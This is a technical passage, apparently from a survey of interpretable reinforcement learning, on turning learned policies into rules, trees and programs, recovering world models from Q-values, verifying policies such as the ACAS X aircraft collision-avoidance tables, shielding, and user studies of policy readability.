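*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network that a program can translate into logical rules. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, in which a formula is an "or" of several "ands", like the braking rule above. The network has a layer of "and" neurons followed by a layer of "or" neurons, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The bias of an "and" neuron is the largest absolute weight minus the sum of all absolute weights. With two weights of 6, the bias is 6 − 12 = −6, so the weighted sum plus the bias is 6 if both inputs are true and −6 if only one is. An "or" neuron has the opposite bias, so one true input is enough.

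After training, a program extracts the rules in four steps:

1. It removes connections that do not affect the agent's behaviour.
2. It replaces each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6, and each smooth transfer function with a step.
3. It again removes unnecessary connections.
4. It turns each remaining neuron into one or more rules.

For a policy that acts at random, the second step changes only the "and" layer and produces a program in ProbLog, the probabilistic language on which DeepProbLog is built.

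Baugh and colleagues tested this on a short corridor with three states, numbered 0 to 2, and a goal at the right-hand end. In state 1, the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped. When the agent could see the state number, the extracted program was "go left in state 1, otherwise go right", which is optimal. A Q-table performed equally well.

The second step caused problems in harder tasks. In one network, an "or" neuron had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 and a bias of 2.05. For inputs of −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, its total was −1.29, so it did not select its action. Rounding changed the inputs to −1, 1 and −1, the bias to 12, and all the weights to 6, so the third input no longer mattered most. The total became 6, and the neuron selected its action alongside another neuron that had already selected a different one.

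In Blackjack, the extracted programs won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the networks before extraction and 42.9% for a Q-table. In Taxi, Baugh and colleagues could not train the network from rewards, so they trained it to imitate another network. After pruning and rounding, the network failed to finish within 200 moves from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states. The network's input was the state number, which rises by 100 when the taxi moves one row. They suspect that this encoding prevented concise rules.

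When extraction succeeds, the rules can also be converted back into a network. For a corridor with doors, Baugh and colleagues first edited the extracted rules by hand to suit two new goals, and the resulting networks behaved optimally without further training.

### Memory: finite-state controllers and reward machines

In another version of the three-state corridor, the agent could see only whether there was a wall on either side. States 1 and 2 then look the same but require different actions. The extracted program went left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419 in both states, so it needs about 9.3 moves on average to reach the goal. An agent that remembers how many moves it has made needs three: right, left, right.

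A finite-state controller provides such a memory. It has a fixed number of memory states, each of which specifies an action and the next memory state for every observation. Suppose the agent in the corridor with the key can see only its cell number. It can use a controller with two memory states, "fetch" and "deliver". In "fetch", the agent goes left until it reaches cell 1, then switches to "deliver" and goes right from then on. If it always starts in "fetch", it earns 6.95 on average over the six starting states. The best deterministic policy without memory earns 4.52, and the optimal policy for an agent that can also see the key earns 7.81. The controller earns less than the optimal policy because an agent that starts with the key still walks to cell 1.

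Programs can infer a controller from traces by starting with a separate memory state for each step and merging memory states as long as the result still reproduces every recorded action. An optimal trace from cell 4 without the key contains both "left" and "right" in cell 2, so the controller needs more than one memory state, but the six initial memory states can merge into two. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard in general, as E. Mark Gold showed in 1978, so many programs merge greedily.

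Too few traces can lead to the wrong controller. If the only trace starts in cell 2 without the key, it shows the agent going left once and then right three times. A controller that always switches to "deliver" after the first move reproduces this trace and also has two memory states. But from cell 4, it goes left once, returns, and pushes against the wall forever.

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that describes the task instead of the policy. Events move it between states and determine the reward. In the corridor task, the event "key picked up" moves the machine to a second state, where the event "door reached" gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. An agent that sees its cell and the machine's state has enough information for ordinary Q-learning, because the machine's state records whether the agent has the key.

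Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) infer similar machines, called subgoal automata, with inductive logic programming. Their system labels each trace according to whether the agent reached the goal, failed permanently or did neither, and searches for a small automaton that classifies all the traces correctly. When a new trace contradicts the automaton, the system learns a new one. Someone still has to define the events, and the system may never find the right automaton if it cannot detect an event such as "key picked up".

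### Programs

A program can combine tests with loops, arithmetic and stored values. For example, the program "While you have no key, go left; then go right until you reach the door" works for a corridor of any length. A researcher can find such programs automatically by defining a small programming language and having a computer search it, guided by the learned policy.

For example, a language with the actions "left" and "right", if-then-else statements, and the conditions "has the key", "cell ≤ 1", "cell ≤ 2" and "cell ≤ 3" has 18 programs with at most one "if". The search tries the shortest programs first, starting with "left". This fails because the table gives "right" for cell 3 with the key. The search records this counterexample and tries "right", which fails in cell 4 without the key. Only two of the 18 programs handle both states correctly, one using the condition "has the key" and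 the other "cell ≤ 3". Cell 3 without the key rules out the second, so three rows of the table are enough to find the correct program.

But the number of programs grows quickly. The same language has 256 programs with two "ifs" and 5,120 with three, even without loops or numbers. PIRL (Verma et al., 2018) therefore starts from a template written by a person. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the version whose actions are closest to those of a neural policy, and expands the comparison to include states that the program visits. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs were slower than the neural policy but drove more smoothly and coped better with unfamiliar tracks. This local search can miss a better program that differs in several places. Like VIPER, it may also imitate a policy that no short program can match.

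### What one policy reveals about the environment

Rules and programs describe what an agent does, but a learned table may also contain information about how the environment works. A policy for a single goal contains little of this information. In the corridor, the policy shows that "left" is better than "right" when the agent is in cell 4 without the key, but it does not show where either move leads.

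Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that a deterministic optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The result assumes that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and it holds for any non-constant reward that depends on the state.

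The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state also swaps those actions in the optimal policy. Each of the mⁿ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and almost every environment has only one optimal policy. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides log₂(mⁿ) bits of information about the environment. With six states and two actions, this is six bits, while a full description of the environment needs 60 independent transition probabilities.

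### Recovering transitions from Q-values

We can learn much more from Q-values, including where each move leads. If we know the rewards in a deterministic environment, we can subtract the reward from a Q-value and divide by γ to get the value of the next state. In the corridor, "left" from cell 2 without the key has a Q-value of 7.29 and no reward, so the next state must be worth 7.29 / 0.9 = 8.1. Only cell 1 with the key has this value, so the move must lead there. All six states have different values, so we can recover the effects of all twelve moves this way.

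This fails when several states have the same value. In the 10-by-10 grid, going right and going up often lead to cells of equal value, so the Q-table does not determine which action leads where. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, prove that for almost every choice of rewards in a finite deterministic MDP, exact Q-values for a single goal determine every transition. Adding a little random noise to the rewards before training removes the ties with probability 1.

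Randomness makes the problem harder, because a Q-value then depends only on the average value of the possible next states. The value of 8.1 could mean that the agent always reaches cell 1. It could also mean that the agent jumps to cell 3 with the key 30% of the time and stays where it is otherwise, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.29 is about 8.1. Each additional goal gives the states different values and so provides another equation:

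Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g) = Q(s, a, g)

Here g is the goal, and M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of s′. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of rewards, having as many goals as states is enough. If an action can lead to at most N known states, N − 1 goals are enough, so a move that either succeeds or leaves the agent in place needs only one. Using other policies or discount factors with the same goal does not generally help. For any number of states from four upwards, the researchers construct environments that remain ambiguous even with the Q-values for every policy and discount factor.

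The P-learning algorithm starts with a guess about the transition probabilities and adjusts it until the equations fit the Q-values as well as possible. If there are too few goals, the undetermined part of the answer comes from the initial guess.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on three versions of a grid with four rooms. They needed one goal to recover the transitions almost perfectly when moves were deterministic, four when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on the same research, gives results for a grid with 68 states. With 40 goals, the recovered transitions were perfect, and the agent could use them to plan a shortest route around a forbidden cell. With 35 goals its route was too long, and with 30 it behaved dangerously.

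The method needs the rewards as well as the Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments. Anyone who has the training records can estimate the transition probabilities more simply by counting transitions. Recovery is therefore most useful when only the trained agent is available. It could then supply the environment model that a method such as OMDT needs.

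### Recovering transitions from goal-conditioned policies

Even without Q-values, an agent's actions can reveal the transition probabilities if the agent can pursue many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study policies that receive a goal as an additional input. A goal may consist of up to n steps, such as reaching certain states in a given order, or offer a choice between several such sequences. They make the following assumptions:

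- The environment is finite, does not change over time, and has at least two actions.
- The agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The corridor does not meet the second condition, because an agent that has picked up the key can never be without it again.

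Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes its first action. For example, suppose an action leads to a certain state with an unknown probability P. The agent can aim for that result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A good agent chooses the more likely goal. If it changes its choice near k = 40 when n is 50, P must be about 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from P by at most

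√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the agent is optimal, P is 0.5 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.1. The bound is less useful for rare events, because when P is 0.01 the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the size of P.

The experiments tested a simplified algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from random experience, and those with more experience could handle longer goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which an agent still performed well on average. The algorithm worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption.

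Later research has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to those two settings. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the fact that agents perform better on some tasks than on others. It treats each transition separately, using goals whose maximum probability of success depends only on that transition's probability. An agent could then have a reliable model of only some parts of its environment.

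These theorems show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment but, as Richens and colleagues stress, not whether the agent uses that information to plan. If the agent is wrong about the environment but acts consistently on its beliefs, the same algorithm recovers those beliefs instead of the true probabilities.

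## Checking an extracted policy: safety properties and human readers

Engineers often want a symbolic policy because they can verify it, but they can also verify the table directly if the MDP is finite and its environment model is known. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. A model checker can then calculate the probability that the chain satisfies a stated property, whether the actions come from a table, a tree or a neural network.

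### Model checking the table itself

Suppose that each move in the corridor goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. An engineer wants to know how likely the agent is to enter cell 4 before it has fetched the key. Let h₂ and h₃ be this probability for an agent without the key in cells 2 and 3. The optimal policy goes left in both cells, so

h₂ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × h₃

h₃ = 0.9 × h₂ + 0.1 × 1

The 0 appears because a correct move from cell 2 fetches the key, and the 1 because a wrong move from cell 3 ends in cell 4. The solution is h₂ = 1/91 (about 1%) and h₃ = 10/91 (about 11%). Model checkers solve equations like these for millions of states.

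The one-test tree for the corridor gives the same six actions as the table, so it has the same Markov chain and the same two probabilities. A tree that differs from the table needs its own check, even if the two agree in most states. Changing a single entry so that the agent goes right in cell 2 without the key raises the probabilities to 9/19 and 10/19, or about 47% and 53%. For the same reason, if the original policy stays in control, a proof about an imperfect extracted tree does not cover it.

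### What a rule adds

Extraction is still useful to people who have to understand or change the policy. Ashok and colleagues found the bug in their cruise-control model by reading an 11-node tree, and Baugh and colleagues edited extracted rules by hand to suit new goals. After an edit like this, someone has to check the policy again.

A rule also lets one calculation cover corridors of every length, as in the earlier proof about reaching the door. In a corridor of n cells with the same unreliable moves, an agent that follows "without the key, go left" and starts in cell i reaches cell n before it has the key with probability

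(9^(i−1) − 1) / (9^(n−1) − 1)

For n = 4, this gives the 1/91 and 10/91 found above. For ten cells and a start in cell 2, it gives about one in 48 million.

Verification may also be faster for simpler policies, but the evidence is somewhat indirect. Bastani and colleagues compared verification times for trees and neural networks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that these times are hard to compare because the two kinds of policy require very different verification software. They therefore tested only networks, using 500 random questions per environment. Each question was whether the policy could choose an action from a given range somewhere in a given region of states. The time needed to rule this out grew exponentially with network size.

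### Predictions outside the training problem

People also use rules to predict what an agent will do in new situations. Suppose someone moves the key to cell 3 and puts the agent in cell 2. A reader can predict from the rule "without the key, go left" that the agent will walk away from the key and, if every move works as intended, push against the wall in cell 1 forever. If moves go the wrong way with probability 0.1, the agent will reach the key after 100 moves on average.

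The table supports only the first step of this prediction. It has a row for cell 2 without the key, and the best action there is "left". It has no trained row for cell 1 without the key, because that state could not occur in the original corridor. The agent's next move depends on how the programmer handled states without trained rows. If their values are all zero and the program breaks ties in favour of "right", the agent will move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 instead of staying at the wall.

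The rule thus covers more states than the table, and for the extra states it is only a guess about the agent. The relational rule "without the key, go towards the key" matches the table equally well in the original corridor, but after the change it predicts the wrong first move for this agent. Agreement in the training states therefore cannot show which rule describes the agent. Here the table's row for cell 2 shows it, but in general someone has to test the agent in the new environment.

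### ACAS X: decision tables for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. The systems' decisions come from large tables that engineers computed from MDPs. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, succeeds a rule-based system called TCAS and tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

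von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how to compute such a table, using an early published version of the system. A state records the difference in height between the two aircraft, their climbing rates, the previous advisory, whether the pilot is following it, and the number of seconds until the aircraft are at the same horizontal position. The first three quantities have 21 possible values each. With 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response and a countdown of 40 seconds, this makes 4,815,720 states.

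The model includes random changes in climbing rates and slow pilots. Each second, a pilot who has not yet responded to an initial advisory to climb or descend starts following it with probability 1/6. The designers assign a cost to a near mid-air collision, and further costs to alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory and reversing it. The table T then follows from the end of the countdown backwards:

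T₀(s, a) = the cost of a near collision if s is one, and 0 otherwise

Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in state s, and t is the number of seconds left. This is a Q-table with costs instead of rewards and a countdown instead of a discount factor. In flight, most situations fall between the listed values, so the system takes a weighted average of the surrounding entries and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

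von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked the table together with its MDP, without extracting anything. PRISM, a widely used model checker, could load a simplified version of the problem but not analyse it, so they wrote their own program. Since each step of the calculation needs only the values for the previous second, the program keeps just 2.5% of the values in memory. The two researchers examined three kinds of undesirable behaviour:

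- **Near collisions.** From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always responded immediately, it was only 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, so almost all of the risk in this model comes from late responses.
- **Missing advisories.** In some states the table gives no advisory although the probability of a near collision is above 10%. The probability of getting into such a state was at most 0.3%.
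- **Split advisories.** The system can issue an alert, cancel it and then issue another. In one example it advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice, and told the pilot to descend a second later. A possible reason is that cancelling an alert and starting a new one costs less than reversing it directly.

These probabilities depend on how finely the model divides heights and climbing rates. Averaged over the starting states, the estimated probability of a near collision was 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ with 41 values for each quantity. It fell to 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ with 101 values for each climbing rate and 201 for the height difference. Simulating almost 39 million encounters without a grid gave an estimate between 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴.

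However, when von Essen and Giannakopoulou computed new tables on finer grids with the original costs, the tables had lower expected costs overall but led to more near collisions, because they gave fewer alerts. Their checks used the same assumptions about pilots and aircraft as the calculation of the tables, so if real pilots behave differently, the table and its verification could both be wrong.

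### Proving which advisories are safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared a later and much larger table with logical formulas that they derived from the geometry of an encounter rather than from the table. Each formula describes a safe region, the situations in which following a given advisory cannot lead to a near collision under stated assumptions. In a near collision, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

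Consider an advisory to climb. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft in feet, v the speed at which this distance shrinks, and y(t) the height of our aircraft above the other after t seconds if the pilot climbs as slowly as the advisory permits. The advisory is safe if

∀t: |r − vt| > 500 ∨ y(t) > 100

For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It is more than 100 feet above the other aircraft after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft need more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot might first spend three seconds accelerating downwards at a third of gravity, this threshold rises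 to about 17 seconds.

A formula that covers every moment t is convenient for a proof but slow to evaluate, so Jeannin and colleagues wrote a second version that divides the possible distances into cases and needs only arithmetic. They proved the two versions equivalent with the theorem prover KeYmaera, and also proved that an aircraft avoids near collisions if it starts in a safe region and receives only advisories that the formulas permit. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) still uses both kinds of formula for ACAS X, one for clarity and the other for speed.

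Jeannin and colleagues then compared the formulas with the table's advisory at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, they found a safer alternative for 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%. The other 97.7% include points at which no advisory could guarantee safety, so that figure is not the share of points where the table's advisory is safe. Both percentages weight every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft encounter that situation.

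In one counterexample, our aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft was 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and 22 seconds away horizontally. Without an advisory, our aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the other. The table advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeyed and levelled off, the two aircraft would come within 67 feet of each other vertically. The researchers traced the mistake mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

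Many of the other counterexamples may be harmless. The formulas assume that the pilot follows an advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. The proof also assumes perfect sensors, no turns, and another aircraft without a collision-avoidance system.

The comparison did not cover situations between the grid points either. Suppose the expected costs of three advisories are 0, 10 and 4 at one grid point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. Halfway between them, the averages are 5, 5 and 4, so the system chooses the third advisory, although it is not the best at either grid point.

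Later research reduced some of these limitations. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) uses a logic of games to let the two pilots make independent decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work and presents a method that automatically derives the arithmetic version of the formulas.

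### From the table to the aircraft

A smaller approximation of a verified table has to be checked separately. For ACAS Xu, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores, which engineers reduced to a table of just over 2 gigabytes with 120 million states and five advisories. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate this table in about a thousandth of the space. When the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advice 90–94% of the time. Across 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network performed better than the table on their measures of safety and operation.

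Good average performance did not guarantee safety. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) notes that researchers found thousands of cases in which networks trained on a collision-avoidance table gave advice that violated a safety property. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks in a standard ACAS Xu test set violate a property about distant, slower aircraft.

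A verified table is only one part of an aircraft's equipment. A European Union regulation (2025) allows large turbine aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of the latest TCAS version, and the FAA has approved standards for it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators simulated how ACAS Xa would have performed. Wagner (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ACAS Xa would have warned the airliner's crew of nearby traffic eight seconds earlier than TCAS did.

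ACAS Xa would still not have issued them an advisory to climb or descend, because a separate rule suppresses such advisories close to the ground, below 900 feet for a descending aircraft. In the simulations, lowering that limit to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The Air Current reports that the investigators have recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory.

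### Shielding

A shield is a program that monitors an agent and blocks actions that would violate a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a method for building shields automatically from a temporal logic rule and a simplified model of the environment. A simple version marks all forbidden states, then repeatedly marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state. When there are no more states to mark, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

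If the agent must never enter cell 4 without the key and all moves work as intended, the shield blocks only the move right from cell 3 without the key. This keeps any learner safe in the corridor but does not ensure that it completes the task, since the shield also permits the altered policy that never fetches the key.

If moves can go the wrong way, either action in cell 3 might take the agent to cell 4. The procedure therefore marks cell 3, and then cell 2 for the same reason, so no shield can guarantee safety. A shield can instead allow an action if the probability of a violation is below a limit, assuming that the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. With a limit of 20%, the shield blocks "right" in cell 3, where the probability is 90%, but allows it in cell 2, where the probability is 10%.

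An agent that goes right every time it returns to cell 2 takes this permitted risk repeatedly. Its total probability of entering cell 4 without the key is 47%, as in the altered policy above. Limiting the risk of each decision therefore does not limit the total risk. Engineers can find the total risk by model checking the policy together with its shield.

A shield needs a model of which actions are dangerous, but not of how the agent makes decisions, so it can protect a table or a network without any extraction. In most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, agents learned better with a shield than without one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TEMPEST, which is based on the model checker Storm, as the only available program for constructing shields in probabilistic environments. The paper connects it to Gymnasium, a common programming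 interface for reinforcement learning.

Jeannin and colleagues proposed using their safe regions in a similar way. ACAS X could check each advisory against the formulas and replace an unsafe one whenever a safe one exists. This would guarantee safety whenever the proof's assumptions hold, but the system would need an additional component. They also suggested giving unsafe advisories a very large penalty, either when computing the table or during flight. That would fit the existing design more easily, but someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be.

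### Measuring readability without readers

Kohler and colleagues tested whether a computer could stand in for human readers. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions. Their example is a policy for Mountain Car, an exercise in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. For position x and velocity v, it calculates

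left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

no push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

and takes the action with the largest result. At x = −0.5 and v = 0, the results are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. A person needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons for each decision, whereas each step in a decision tree requires only one comparison.

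The researchers trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Before they rewrote the programs, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements whatever their size, which contradicts earlier findings that people consider large trees harder to understand than small ones. After rewriting, trees were faster than neural networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. The type of policy that best combined reward with readability depended on the task, and was a network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

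These results show that the two measurements capture different things, and that trees rank first on one of them, as they do in several earlier user studies. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show that either measurement predicts how well people will understand a new policy.

### Testing policies on people

In most user studies, participants see a policy and a state and predict which action the agent will take. Silva and colleagues used this design with 15 participants and Cart-Pole policies. Each participant saw a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network, and predicted each one's action in five states.

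*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) tested how well people could work out a simulated driving agent's acceleration and lane changes from a tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network. Each participant made three attempts with each format, giving six answers per format. Participants predicted the tree's outputs significantly more accurately than the network's. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable.

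The largest of these studies, in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), recruited 231 participants online and compared a tree, a program and two versions of a text explanation. Overall, trees helped people predict the agent most accurately, but people preferred to use the text. Participants with little experience of computer science predicted significantly better with one of the text versions than with the tree or the program. More experienced participants were more inclined towards trees and programs.

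Format, fatigue and extra information can affect how people read a policy without changing a computer's inference time. A tree and a paragraph that contain the same tests would become the same Python program, with the same speed and size, but one format may suit a particular reader much better. Readers also get tired, which may explain why participants in the driving study did worse in later trials. Extra information about the driving situation slightly slowed them down with the tree and the paragraph but helped them evaluate the network faster.

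Preference and trust are no substitute for accuracy either, since the format people liked best in the larger study did not give the best predictions overall. *ReShap* (2026) measures accuracy, response time and trust separately, with 50 participants who infer the actions of a decision tree for MsPacman. All participants see the same tree, so the study cannot show whether another kind of policy would be easier to understand.

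Predicting single actions is also a limited test of understanding. A participant could correctly predict each move of the altered corridor policy without noticing that the agent will never fetch the key. To test whether a description helps people catch such errors, researchers would have to ask participants where the agent ends up or which rule needs to change.

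## Moving from tables to neural policies

Suppose the corridor agent receives a camera image instead of the cell number and the state of the key. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10²⁹⁵⁹² different images. A neural network can learn to act well on such images, but most methods for tables no longer apply directly.

When states are images, there are too many to list. dtControl therefore has no table rows to reproduce, and OMDT would need a variable for every pair of image and action. VIPER works better because it learns a tree from a sample of visited states, but a tree that matches the network on that sample may differ from it on other states.

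The features also have no given meaning, so a tree that tests single pixels would be unreadable. Researchers usually add an object detector and write the policy in terms of the objects it finds.

The environment model is usually unknown too, although a simulator may exist. Engineers can then only estimate value loss and the probability of failure. For the ten-cell corridor, a formula gave a probability of about one in 48 million that the agent reaches the door's cell without the key. Establishing a bound that low by simulation, with 95% confidence, would require about 144 million runs without a failure.

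### Logic policies over detected objects

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, presented NUDGE, a program that learns weighted first-order rules. One of their test games, GetOut, resembles the corridor: the agent has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding an enemy. A typical rule is "go right if you do not have the key and the key is to your right". NUDGE works in four steps:

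1. An object detector lists the objects in the image with their types and positions.
2. Functions written by people turn this list into facts with probabilities, such as "the enemy is close to the agent".
3. A search starts from elementary rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose actions best match those of a trained neural network.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the rules.

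In the experiments, all agents received the objects directly from the game, so the results do not test the first step. NUDGE earned more than a neural PPO agent in the game 3Fishes, varied less between runs in GetOut, and learned faster in Loot, a game about keys and chests. The differences were larger when the researchers changed the games after training:

| Changed game | Random agent | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
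|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes, colour matters instead of size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut, larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot, chests in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

The first row measures how easily people can edit the policy, because the researchers manually replaced the condition "is bigger" with "has the same colour". They changed nothing for the other two games, so those rows are evidence that the rules generalise.

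Reading the rules without their weights can be misleading. In the original Loot game, NUDGE earned 5.66. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the same rules but set every weight to 1, the agent earned 0.51, about as much as a random agent.

People chose NUDGE's predicates, wrote the functions that calculate them, and provided the initial rules. Baugh and colleagues add that NUDGE needs "mode declarations", which define the rules the search may consider. Experts also supervised the set of rules for the Atari games Asterix and Freeway, where NUDGE performed about as well as an older neural agent or better. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a sufficiently expressive vocabulary and leave discovering predicates automatically to future work.

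Later systems reduce this work in different ways. *BlendRL* (2024) combines a logic policy over objects with a neural policy over pixels, so the rules do not have to cover quick reactions. Its logic policy uses background knowledge that the researchers obtained from language models.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) extended this system to learn what its predicates mean. A single definition of "left of" does not suit every game. In Kangaroo, the player has to be to the left of a ladder and on the same platform, while in Seaquest, a submarine game, height does not matter. A language model provides a general definition, and training adapts it to the game. Training for reward alone often produces meaningless predicates, much like the reasoning shortcuts in supervised learning, so a penalty keeps each predicate close to the general definition. If the penalty is too strong, the predicate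 cannot adapt.

Shindo and colleagues report that GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with hand-made predicates in simplified versions of three Atari games. In the full games, they found a trade-off between earning reward and completing the game's actual goal. Learned predicates are not yet standard. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the task designer still defines the predicates, and the method assumes a function that determines which hold in each state.

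Even with good predicates, rules for every joystick movement can become too numerous to read. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rules only to choose between skills, each a neural network with its own reward. In the corridor, the rules could be "without the key, use 'fetch'" and "with the key, use 'deliver'". A language model helps write the rules and the rewards.

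Sometimes several skills are reasonable. For example, a submarine low on oxygen and close to an enemy could surface or shoot. In one version of the system, the rules only determine which skills are available, and a neural network chooses the one with the highest Q-value. A reader can then see from the rules which skills were available, but not why the network preferred one of them.

Emunds and colleagues describe their agents as competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. In Seaquest, the ordinary agents mostly learned to shoot enemies, while the new agents learned a wider range of skills, partly because each skill had its own reward. The agents again received the objects directly, and the skills remained opaque.

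### Concept bottlenecks and the shortcuts they exposed

A concept bottleneck makes a system calculate named concepts first and base its decision on those alone. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to Atari games. Its agents, called SCoBots, start with a list of objects and calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to act on these values, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree.

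People can guide a SCoBot by removing irrelevant concepts or adding rewards. The table compares average scores with those of a neural PPO agent that learned from images:

| Game | Neural PPO | SCoBot without guidance | SCoBot with guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
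| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

These scores come from a version of the games that repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. In an older version without these repeats, the researchers' own PPO agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The SCoBots therefore did well under equal conditions, but the comparison does not show that they match the best neural results. In Skiing, all of the improvement came from human guidance.

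The trees exposed a shortcut in Pong. The agent should move its paddle to meet the ball, but the tree mainly compared the positions of the two paddles. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.6% correlated, so the agent could play well while largely ignoring the ball.

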